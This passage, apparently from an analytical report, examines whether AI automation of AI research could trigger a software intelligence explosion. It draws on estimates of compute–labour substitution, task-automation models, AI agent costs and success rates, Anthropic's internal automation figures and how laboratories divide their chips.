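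The second estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that one press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The regression is supposed to show how companies change their number of near-frontier experiments as prices change. But that number is research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption fixes it at one third for every company in every year. Once the regression accounts for training compute, the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

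The first estimate relies on the same assumption and is less stable than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the second result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where the condition for acceleration is different. They also point out that adding training compute to the regression changed the result drastically, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

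So the study doesn't establish a value of σ. Its more useful finding is that the answer depends on what counts as an experiment.

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Earlier writers had no estimate from AI, so Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by early 2025, used one from manufacturing. In 2014 the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that with a value that low, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow to a halt before efficiency had improved tenfold. The article doesn't show the calculation, but the claim is consistent with the sevenfold gain worked out above for σ at 0.7.

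Of the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, each around three- to fourfold a year. This also suggests that experiments matter. But, as the article acknowledges, it doesn't show how much worse researchers would have done with fewer of them.

The other observation is that researchers had already automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, and science had not sped up dramatically. This evidence is weaker now, because the tools of early 2025 helped programmers, whereas Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The observation is also more about how one research task limits another than about how experiments limit thinking.

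Epoch AI conceded that all this evidence was low quality and could not rule out a σ of 1 or more. It still concluded that, without better data, people should treat an explosion driven by software alone as unlikely.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he accepts that it is strong. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy, converted to σ, run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With γ at 0.5, those values would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its current pace. Davidson argues that AI research belongs near or above the top of that range.

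Some of his replies only cast doubt on the borrowed figure of 0.7. In the studies behind it, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while an automated laboratory might change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, which is an equally good reason to distrust any constant value, including 1.

Most estimates also cover short periods. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they get in each other's way until the managers reorganise production. Over decades, economies seem to behave more as if σ were 1, and Charles Jones has suggested this is because people invent methods to suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, but finding out which way of organising research works best may itself take experiments.

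He adds that in the extreme case, AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experiment compute. The formula allows this, but it has little bearing on a real laboratory, because the AI researchers' thinking also runs on chips.

Davidson next replies that economic studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee at their company instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If they were assuming a fixed amount of compute, the speed-up from better researchers alone exceeds the maximum possible with σ at 0.7 and γ at 0.5. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are more directly relevant than the 0.7 estimate because they concern AI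 research rather than factories.

Better researchers could also get more from the same chips, for example by stopping unpromising experiments early or testing ideas on smaller models. But small tests may not be enough for the most important discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

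Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of these experiments fell, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute. If σ were close to zero, progress should have slowed sharply. The reply is weaker if σ is 0.7 or 0.8, since the number of researchers was also rising and could have partly made up for the lost experiments.

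Davidson gives the most weight to two further arguments. One is that the ceilings look too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. A ceiling of at least thirtyfold puts σ above about 0.83. He treats research effort and pace as the same thing, and if λ is 0.6 instead, σ must be at least about 0.89. But the argument starts from an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and he grants that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

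There are also several routes to better AI. Researchers might improve the software around a model or have models produce their own training data. Some of these routes may need few experiments, and a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of them.

He concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. That seems a little optimistic even on his own numbers, because with 1,000 times the labour and γ at 0.5, research effort rises about 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

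### The abacus objection

The formula treats compute and labour alike, so a low σ also limits what chips can achieve without more researchers. In the comments on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader used this to attack the formula. If AI companies had all their present staff but only a person with an abacus for compute, the formula with the same low σ would imply that even modern chips would speed up research only about fourfold, which is absurd. The formula gives a similarly absurd result for a world with all of today's chips and a single slow researcher.

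A defender of the formula can argue that these imaginary laboratories start out very short of one input, while real companies spend heavily on both. The weight γ and the ceiling would then be very different.

The commenter's historical argument is harder to dismiss. They estimate that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by three or four. If σ is 0.7 and compute and labour matter equally today, the formula implies that compute was so scarce 13 years ago that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by less than 1%. Few people who remember the field then would believe this. A low σ also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has grown.

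This is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, and it agrees with Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. It is much weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed by far less than eight orders of magnitude.

### Compute's share of past progress

Even a σ of 1, which Davidson considers slightly too favourable, removes most of the case for acceleration. Ho and Whitfill show this with their own estimates of r. They give labour a weight of one third because about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went on compute. The condition (1−γ) × r > 1 multiplies r by that weight, which cuts the returns to a third.

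The estimate of r for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. The estimate that counts growth in both staff and compute falls from 0.80 to 0.27. The corrected figure exceeds 1 only at the top of the range for language models, where it falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

In a calculation that leaves out compute, Chan and colleagues find that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. With Ho and Whitfill's correction, the same values of r imply that progress slows down.

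The correction assumes that an input's share of spending equals its weight in research. This holds if companies can buy as much of each input as they like at a competitive price. But Nvidia's dominance of the market for AI chips may push up the price of compute, and companies may not be able to hire as many excellent researchers as they want at current salaries. Either would make labour's true weight larger than a third. The weight would have to be far larger for the lower estimates of r to reach 1 after the correction. An estimate of 1.26 would need a labour weight of nearly 0.8.

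The correction does not apply to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, which already includes one for limited experiments.

### If better algorithms make experiments cheaper

When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same quality with the same chips. The ceiling and the threefold cut, however, both depend on the assumption that a fixed stock of chips provides a fixed number of experiments. Davidson argues that the increase in experiments undermines the whole objection, which depends on one essential input being unable to grow.

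The growth equation can accommodate this without giving up on compute. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency lets the same chips do m percent more useful experimental work and n percent more cognitive labour. In the simple case where σ is 1, progress keeps speeding up if:

r × [γ × m + (1−γ) × n] > 1

Ho and Whitfill's correction corresponds to m = 0 and n = 1. When compute's weight is two thirds, other values of m and n greatly change the required r.

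| m (experiments) | n (labour) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

An n of 2 matches Davidson and Houlden's speculative estimate of how much a more capable model helps research.

Any m above zero also removes the ceiling when σ is below 1. Research effort then keeps growing, eventually at the rate of the slower-growing input, and acceleration lasts if r times the smaller of m and n exceeds 1. If m and n are both 1, the condition is that r exceeds 1, whatever σ is. The elasticity describes what happens when a laboratory adds labour to a given number of experiments, but not whether better algorithms will increase that number over time.

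So m may matter more than σ, but nobody has measured m. It is zero if useful tests must always be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, because a better algorithm then improves the test and the run equally, and the chips still allow the same number of tests. Whitfill and Wu make this assumption in their second version. A laboratory could avoid this limit for a time by keeping its models at the same level of capability and reducing the compute they need. It could then run more AI researchers and more experiments, but the researchers would not get smarter.

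Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also call the evidence on compute mixed. They think an explosion driven by software is probably impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest runs grow, but they don't know whether that is the case. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests, and further research could improve these extrapolations.

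### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the existing data will not get much further, and they propose experiments. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. Random assignment avoids the main problem with company data, which is that compute, wages and model size all changed together. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

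With γ at 0.5 in the formula, a group given a tenth of the usual compute in such a trial would see its research effort fall to 43% of normal if σ is 2, 32% if σ is 1, and 24% if σ is 0.7. Research results vary so much between teams that distinguishing 32% from 24% would take many teams. The trial would also cover only a tenfold change in the ratio of labour to compute, and much of Davidson's complaint about extrapolation would still apply.

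Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which is directly relevant to m. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this at the largest scale. Third, they propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, an input that formulas with only labour and compute leave out.

The companies could help without running any experiments by publishing how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standardised reports. A few years of such figures would replace the fixed one third in Whitfill and Wu's data, so their second regression could use a number of experiments that varies.

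## Which research tasks can machines take over, and at what cost?

The conditions for acceleration discussed so far assume that AI does all the cognitive labour, but today's laboratories give AI some tasks and keep others. Whether handing over a task makes sense depends on what the finished work costs, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking results.

### What an hour of research costs

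METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks it uses to test AI, to measure how long they take people. According to Tadepalli, these workers receive $50 to $100 an hour, plus performance bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. Experienced software developers in another METR study received $150 an hour. Researchers at the leading AI companies can cost several times as much. If a researcher's salary, shares and overheads total $1 million a year, an hour of their work costs about $500.

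AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a research paper that itemises the AI work behind it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Text that the system has recently processed and stored costs a tenth as much to read again.

That discount matters because agents reread their instructions, files and earlier results at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that this rereading makes agents much more expensive than chatbots, even with the discount. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, an agent that writes 1 million tokens and reads 50 million costs $110 without the discount, but about $20 if the discount applies to nearly all the tokens it reads.

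Two projects from 2026 give a rough hourly cost for AI research agents. The Claude agents that worked on supervising a stronger model used about $18,000 of compute in 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour, though some of this may have paid for experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished AI paper and six days to answer it, then repeated this with a second paper. Each agent had $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credit for experiments. One spent a little over $1,000 and the other about $1,200, which is $7 to $9 an hour.

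An hour of agent time therefore costs between a seventh and a twentieth of what METR paid its developers. But an agent and a person don't get the same amount of work done in an hour. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of crashing training jobs, which would normally take someone two to three days. In the supervision project, 800 agent hours replaced roughly 80 human ones. At $150 an hour, the two researchers' week cost about $12,000, while the agents cost $18,000. But the agents closed 97% of the gap, which made them cheaper per percentage point, at about $190 compared with about $520 for the researchers.

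### Failed attempts and checking

If someone checks every attempt and repeats the task until one succeeds, the average cost is:

cost of a usable result = (cost of running the agent + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

In this example, a person can do a task in eight hours for $1,200. An agent works on the same task for eight hours at $22.50 an hour, or $180, and a person then checks the result at $150 an hour. The table shows what a usable result costs.

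| Success rate | One hour of checking | Four hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | $1,270 | $3,000 |
| 50% | $660 | $1,560 |
| 76% | $430 | $1,030 |

The top and bottom success rates come from Anthropic, which reports that Claude's coding agent succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged the results. With an hour of checking, that improvement cuts the agent's cost from slightly more than a person's to about a third of it.

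Four hours of checking cost $600 per attempt, more than three times as much as the agent. Even if cheaper chips made the agent free, a task with a 50% success rate and four hours of checking per attempt would still cost $1,200 on average, as much as having a person do it.

People also fail at some tasks, which raises the cost of each success. In one of METR's task collections, 61% of human attempts succeeded. Dividing the human cost in the example by that rate raises it to nearly $2,000 per success. A laboratory's own staff probably fail less often because they know its code.

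Spending more on the agent doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since some of the money goes to agents that are making no progress. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that token use on coding tasks varied widely, even between runs of the same task, and that runs that used more tokens were not more successful.

Checking costs even more in open-ended research. For Kirgis and colleagues, researchers graded agents' work on questions from their own unpublished papers, and each review took days. At $150 an hour, two days of review cost $2,400, about twice as much as running the agent, for a total of $3,600. The researchers had spent months on the same questions, and even one month of one person's time costs about $24,000 at the same rate. The agent would therefore be cheaper if more than 15% of its attempts succeeded, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

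A laboratory could also hand over the checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, so people would still need to look for the rest.

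### Cheaper models and dearer frontier runs

The price of getting a fixed level of performance from AI falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that this price fell by a factor of almost 32 a year for higher-performing models. It also found that reaching the best performance available at any time keeps getting more expensive. On some benchmarks, a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models.

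These findings are about different costs. Suppose a research task first becomes possible with the newest model, at a cost of $1,000. At the rate given earlier, better algorithms would divide that cost by about 3.2 each year, and better hardware would divide it by another 1.3, according to Tadepalli's summary of the same work. Together they would lower the cost to about $240 after one year and under $60 after two. By then the laboratory would probably be using a newer model on harder tasks, so its total bill might not fall.

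Some of the savings also require extra compute in advance. A company can train a small model for longer than usual so that it matches a larger one but takes less compute to run. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to take that compute from other uses.

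Prices per token are a poor guide to what a task costs, because models use very different numbers of tokens. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of how well agents do scientific work, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 cost the equivalent of $1.19 per million tokens read and $4.17 per million written, while another model cost $10 and $50. Yet a task cost $0.58 with GLM-5.3 and at most $0.69 with the other model, which must have used far fewer tokens. The cost per task differed much more in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data analysis, where a run cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the average cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

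Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the price per task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. The price data cover 3,208 models between February 2024 and August 2026. But the token counts come from July and August 2026, and Zhu applies them to earlier months too, so about two thirds of the per-task prices rely on later counts. This is reasonable if the models still behave as they did at release, but it can't be checked against measurements from the time.

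These are all prices outsiders pay. A laboratory that runs its own model doesn't pay the profit margin, but it gives up whatever else it could have done with those chips.

### Research as a set of tasks that need one another

A low cost per task helps only with the tasks that machines can do. Tadepalli's October 2026 model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much output a chip produces on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so a laboratory that writes code a hundred times faster but chooses experiments no faster than before doesn't become a hundred times more productive.

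If a is the share of tasks that AI can do, H is human labour and M is machine labour, research capacity is:

[a^(1/σ_T) × M^((σ_T−1)/σ_T) + (1−a)^(1/σ_T) × H^((σ_T−1)/σ_T)]^(σ_T/(σ_T−1))

M is the number of chips running AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency, in units of human labour. The task elasticity, σ_T, is below 1 because the tasks need one another. When σ_T is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

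research capacity = 1 ÷ [a²/M + (1−a)²/H]

Suppose human labour H is 1, machine labour M is 10, and AI can do half the tasks. People then work only on the other half, so each human task gets twice as much labour as before, and each machine task gets 20 times as much. The laboratory's overall capacity is like the average speed of a traveller who covers half of a route at 20 kilometres an hour and the other half at 2. The average is only 3.6 kilometres an hour, because nearly all the time goes on the slow half. Even with infinite speed on the fast half, the average would be only 4.

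If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can put ten times the original labour into each remaining task, and machines put about 11 times the original labour into theirs. Neither group slows the other much, and capacity rises to about 11 times its original level.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Machine labour of 10 | Machine labour of 100 | Unlimited machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
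| 90% | 11 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 10,000 |

The top row shows that efficiency gains alone stop helping once machines do their half of the work almost instantly, because the human tasks then take up nearly all the time. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how slow-growing parts of an economy come to dominate its costs.

Greater capability alone also adds little, but for a different reason. In the column for machine labour of 10, raising the share of tasks machines can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to capacity, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. People even return to some of the automated tasks. The laboratory has 11 units of labour in total, so its capacity cannot exceed 11 however it divides them.

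The limit that human tasks impose depends strongly on σ_T. With half the tasks automated, the limit is 2 if σ_T is zero, 4 if it is 0.5 and 5.9 if it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Nobody has estimated σ_T for AI research. The 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and ultimately from studies of how labour and capital substitute for each other.

Once AI can do a task, the model counts any further improvement on that task as greater efficiency. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would therefore count as more ordinary labour on that task. This brings back the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, now within each task. This also means the model leaves out any acceleration from superhuman research judgment, which is central to some other forecasts.

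### Two returns instead of one

In this model, progress keeps speeding up only if efficiency returns and capability returns both exceed 1, meaning that both kinds of improvement outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency returns are r from the earlier sections. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Efficiency returns are 1.07, as discussed earlier, and Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. On these central estimates, doubling cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the limit on research capacity elevenfold, when a doubling would be enough for acceleration. Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold for acceleration, and they are the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations.

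Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, and these are the simulations that end in acceleration. Only capability returns exceed 1 in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges from which the simulations draw their values, which were chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion.

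The capability estimate looks comfortable, but it depends on a chain of other estimates:

capability returns = (k × software share × growth of time horizons) ÷ [(1−σ_T) × growth of research staff]

The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a natural-log growth rate of 1.93 a year. Some of this growth came from larger training runs. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep enlarging its runs, so only the 46% of the growth attributed to better software applies to it. The number k, which describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks, is 1.31. Research staff grow at a rate of 0.86.

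Changing one input rarely brings the result below 1. It falls to about 2.3 with the slower horizon trend since 2019, to 1.4 with the lowest value of k that Tadepalli considers, and to 1.3 if σ_T is zero. But combining the lowest k with a σ_T of zero lowers it to about 0.5.

The model leaves out both training compute and experiment compute, so these returns may overstate a real laboratory's gains. In the two-input formula from the previous section, with σ at 0.7 and equal weights, multiplying cognitive labour by 11 while holding the number of experiments fixed would multiply research effort by only about 2.5.

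### From time horizons to task shares

No public list of all AI research tasks shows which ones machines can do, so Tadepalli infers the share of work they can do from models' time horizons. The method ranks tasks by how long they take a person and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It weights tasks by length, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. For long tasks, it also assumes that each doubling of length reduces the working hours in tasks above that length by the same fraction, which is set by a parameter k. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets machines take over about 60% of the remaining work.

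The value of k comes from 96 of METR's test tasks for which people's completion times are known. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total hours. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks by early 2026. At that task length, the fitted curve leaves 18% of the hours to people, so AI should have been able to do about 82% of research.

Anthropic has published figures that can be used to test this result. The company sorted its AI research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted them by the staff time they take and rated how much of the work in each Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the rating scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At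 AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In August it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. No area had reached AL5 by then.

In early 2026, time horizons implied that AI could do 82% of research, but Claude led almost none of the research at Anthropic. One possible reason for the gap is that the 82% figure assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work that a person would delegate. Tadepalli cites a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. In that model, a system that completes half of its 12-hour tasks would reach 90% reliability only on tasks shorter than two hours, which make up less than 26% of the hours in METR's sample.

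METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. They have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and they need little background knowledge. Research projects often take months, but no measured task in the sample is longer than 18.5 hours, and only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than four. The part of the curve that matters most is therefore based on very few observations. Choosing different tasks can also push the result the other way. None of the software jobs in METR's study of developers took more than ten hours, because METR had asked for short ones, so a 12-hour horizon would cover all of them.

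The calibration uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks, so an error in the share's level may not matter. For instance, requiring greater reliability shortens the time horizon but doesn't seem to change how fast it doubles. But the rate doesn't match Anthropic's figures either. The horizon method predicts that the human share falls by a factor of about 3.5 every six months, while the share of work that Claude didn't lead fell from just over 99% to 74%, a factor of only 1.3. Using this slower rate and changing nothing else lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for lasting acceleration.

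Two readings from one company can't settle this. The human share might fall slowly at first and faster later, as AI reaches the most common kinds of work. Staff may also take months to hand over tasks that AI can already do. But the result weakens the claim that capability is safely above the threshold and only efficiency is in doubt.

### How much is a quarter of the work worth?

Anthropic's figures have problems too. The company built them from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risks of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic also weights tasks by staff time, which may have little to do with how much a task contributes to the next model.

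The choice between "leads" and "collaborates" matters even more. If only the 26% that Claude leads counts as automated, the formula with σ_T at 0.5 limits research capacity to 1.8 times its original level, however many agents the company runs. If the 90% counts, the limit is 100 times the original level. The true limit must lie between these, since close collaboration saves people some but not all of their time on a task.

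A large automated workforce can be expensive even at low hourly rates. Mint's article on the index reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At the $7 to $22.50 an hour of the two research projects above, running that many agents day and night would cost between $1.8 billion and $5.9 billion a year, though Anthropic's real cost is probably different.

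### Open-ended research

The tasks that remain with people may be the hardest to hand over. The most direct test of this is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when the inputs to a model for tabular data differ from what it was trained on. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors also knew the questions well enough to judge the results.

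The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, needing help only with one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Nine of the eleven project collaborators surveyed before the experiment had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1. Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had tried first, but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, which didn't work, and then made what one author called "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal would.

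Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the experiment's built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

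Both agents finished with more than half of their budget unspent, even after a 24-hour extension, so more machine labour of the same kind would have made little difference. In Tadepalli's terms, they were short of capability, which cheaper chips or more efficient models would not have fixed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written them. Better software around the model might also have helped, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways in a repeat on one paper. Newer models are available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

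Agents do much better when a task has a clear score. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The supervision project also had a score that the agents could keep trying to raise. Failed attempts also waste less time when there is a clear score, because nobody has to spend days reading the result.

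AI's research judgment may be improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would do next. Its best model in November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, judged the choices. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. In November 2026, an outside assessment by METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

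Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended and how much aims to improve a known score. With σ_T at 0.5, if 30% of research needs judgment that only people have, unlimited machine labour could raise research capacity at most 11-fold. If only 5% does, the limit is 400-fold, and a shortage of chips would probably hold research back long before a shortage of people did.

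## How is a limited stock of chips divided, and how fast can it grow?

The formulas so far treat cognitive labour and experiment compute as separate inputs. But AI researchers run on the same stock of chips that a laboratory uses for running experiments, training its next model and serving paying customers, so the laboratory has to decide how to divide it.

### The value of the last chip

If one more chip running AI researchers would add more to a laboratory's progress than one more chip running experiments, the laboratory should move a chip from experiments to researchers. Each further move adds less, because more researchers share fewer experiments. The laboratory should stop when an extra chip would add the same amount of progress in either use. The same rule applies to chips used for training models and serving customers, although the company must first decide how much money faster research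 is worth.

Because of this rule, an input's share of spending can stand in for its weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill's correction assumed. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if a company divides its budget badly, the shares still show what its managers believe about each input.

A laboratory with 100 chips might use 40 for customers, 10 to train its next model and 50 for research. In this example, each research chip runs either one AI researcher or one experiment, and researchers and experiments matter equally. If σ, which measures how easily labour replaces experiments, is 1, research effort is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of experiments. Ten researchers and 40 experiments give 20 units of effort, while 25 of each give 25 units. At the even split, an extra chip for either use adds about half a unit, so moving a chip from one use to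 the other gains nothing.

A better model lets each chip run four researchers, so the 25 chips that ran 25 researchers now run 100, and research effort doubles to 50 units. An extra experiment chip now adds one unit, because four times as many researchers have ideas to test. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

| σ | Gain from one more experiment chip, before | Gain after | Best new split of the 50 chips | Research effort with that split |
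|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 17 for researchers, 33 for experiments | 44 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25 for each | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 40 for researchers, 10 for experiments | 63 |

When machine labour needs less compute, an experiment chip becomes more valuable in every row, even when σ is 2 and the laboratory should run fewer experiments than before. Duplicated effort reduces how much this raises the chip's contribution to the pace of progress. With λ at 0.6, an extra experiment chip adds 2.1 times as much to the pace as it did before the change if σ is 0.5, but only 1.1 times as much if σ is 2.

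In this example, once the laboratory has settled on the best new split, its last research chip adds about 1.8 to 2.5 times as much research effort as before. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, rented for around $2 an hour, or $17,500 a year. If an hour of research on that chip used to be worth $2 to the laboratory and is now worth $4, the laboratory should stop serving any customer who brings in less than $4 for the same hour. It should also try to rent more chips, and if its competitors do the same, rents go up.

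How well a real chip runs agents depends heavily on its memory and its connections to other chips, as well as on how fast it does arithmetic. A November 2026 analysis by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. New hardware is therefore lowering the price of machine labour faster than the price of arithmetic, much as the better model did in the example.

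### Where the chips go

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on running models and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it had spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the actual 2024 spending on research compute at about $2 billion, and added the training compute for a total of $5 billion in research and development. It estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of that total.

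OpenAI used about 7% of its chips that year to train released models, 66% for other research and development, and the rest to serve customers.

The estimate of 10% is rough, mostly because outsiders know little about the largest run, which produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even if all the high figures are right, the run cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research and development total. The spending figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year.

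Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

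Final training runs probably take a small share of compute, since they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on research compute as either of the others. Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it.

The remaining 77 to 90% includes generating training data and training models that the company never released, and neither counts as experiment compute here. Experiments leave chips idle more often, while people fix failed jobs or wait between runs, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the cost.

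### What the reports disagree about

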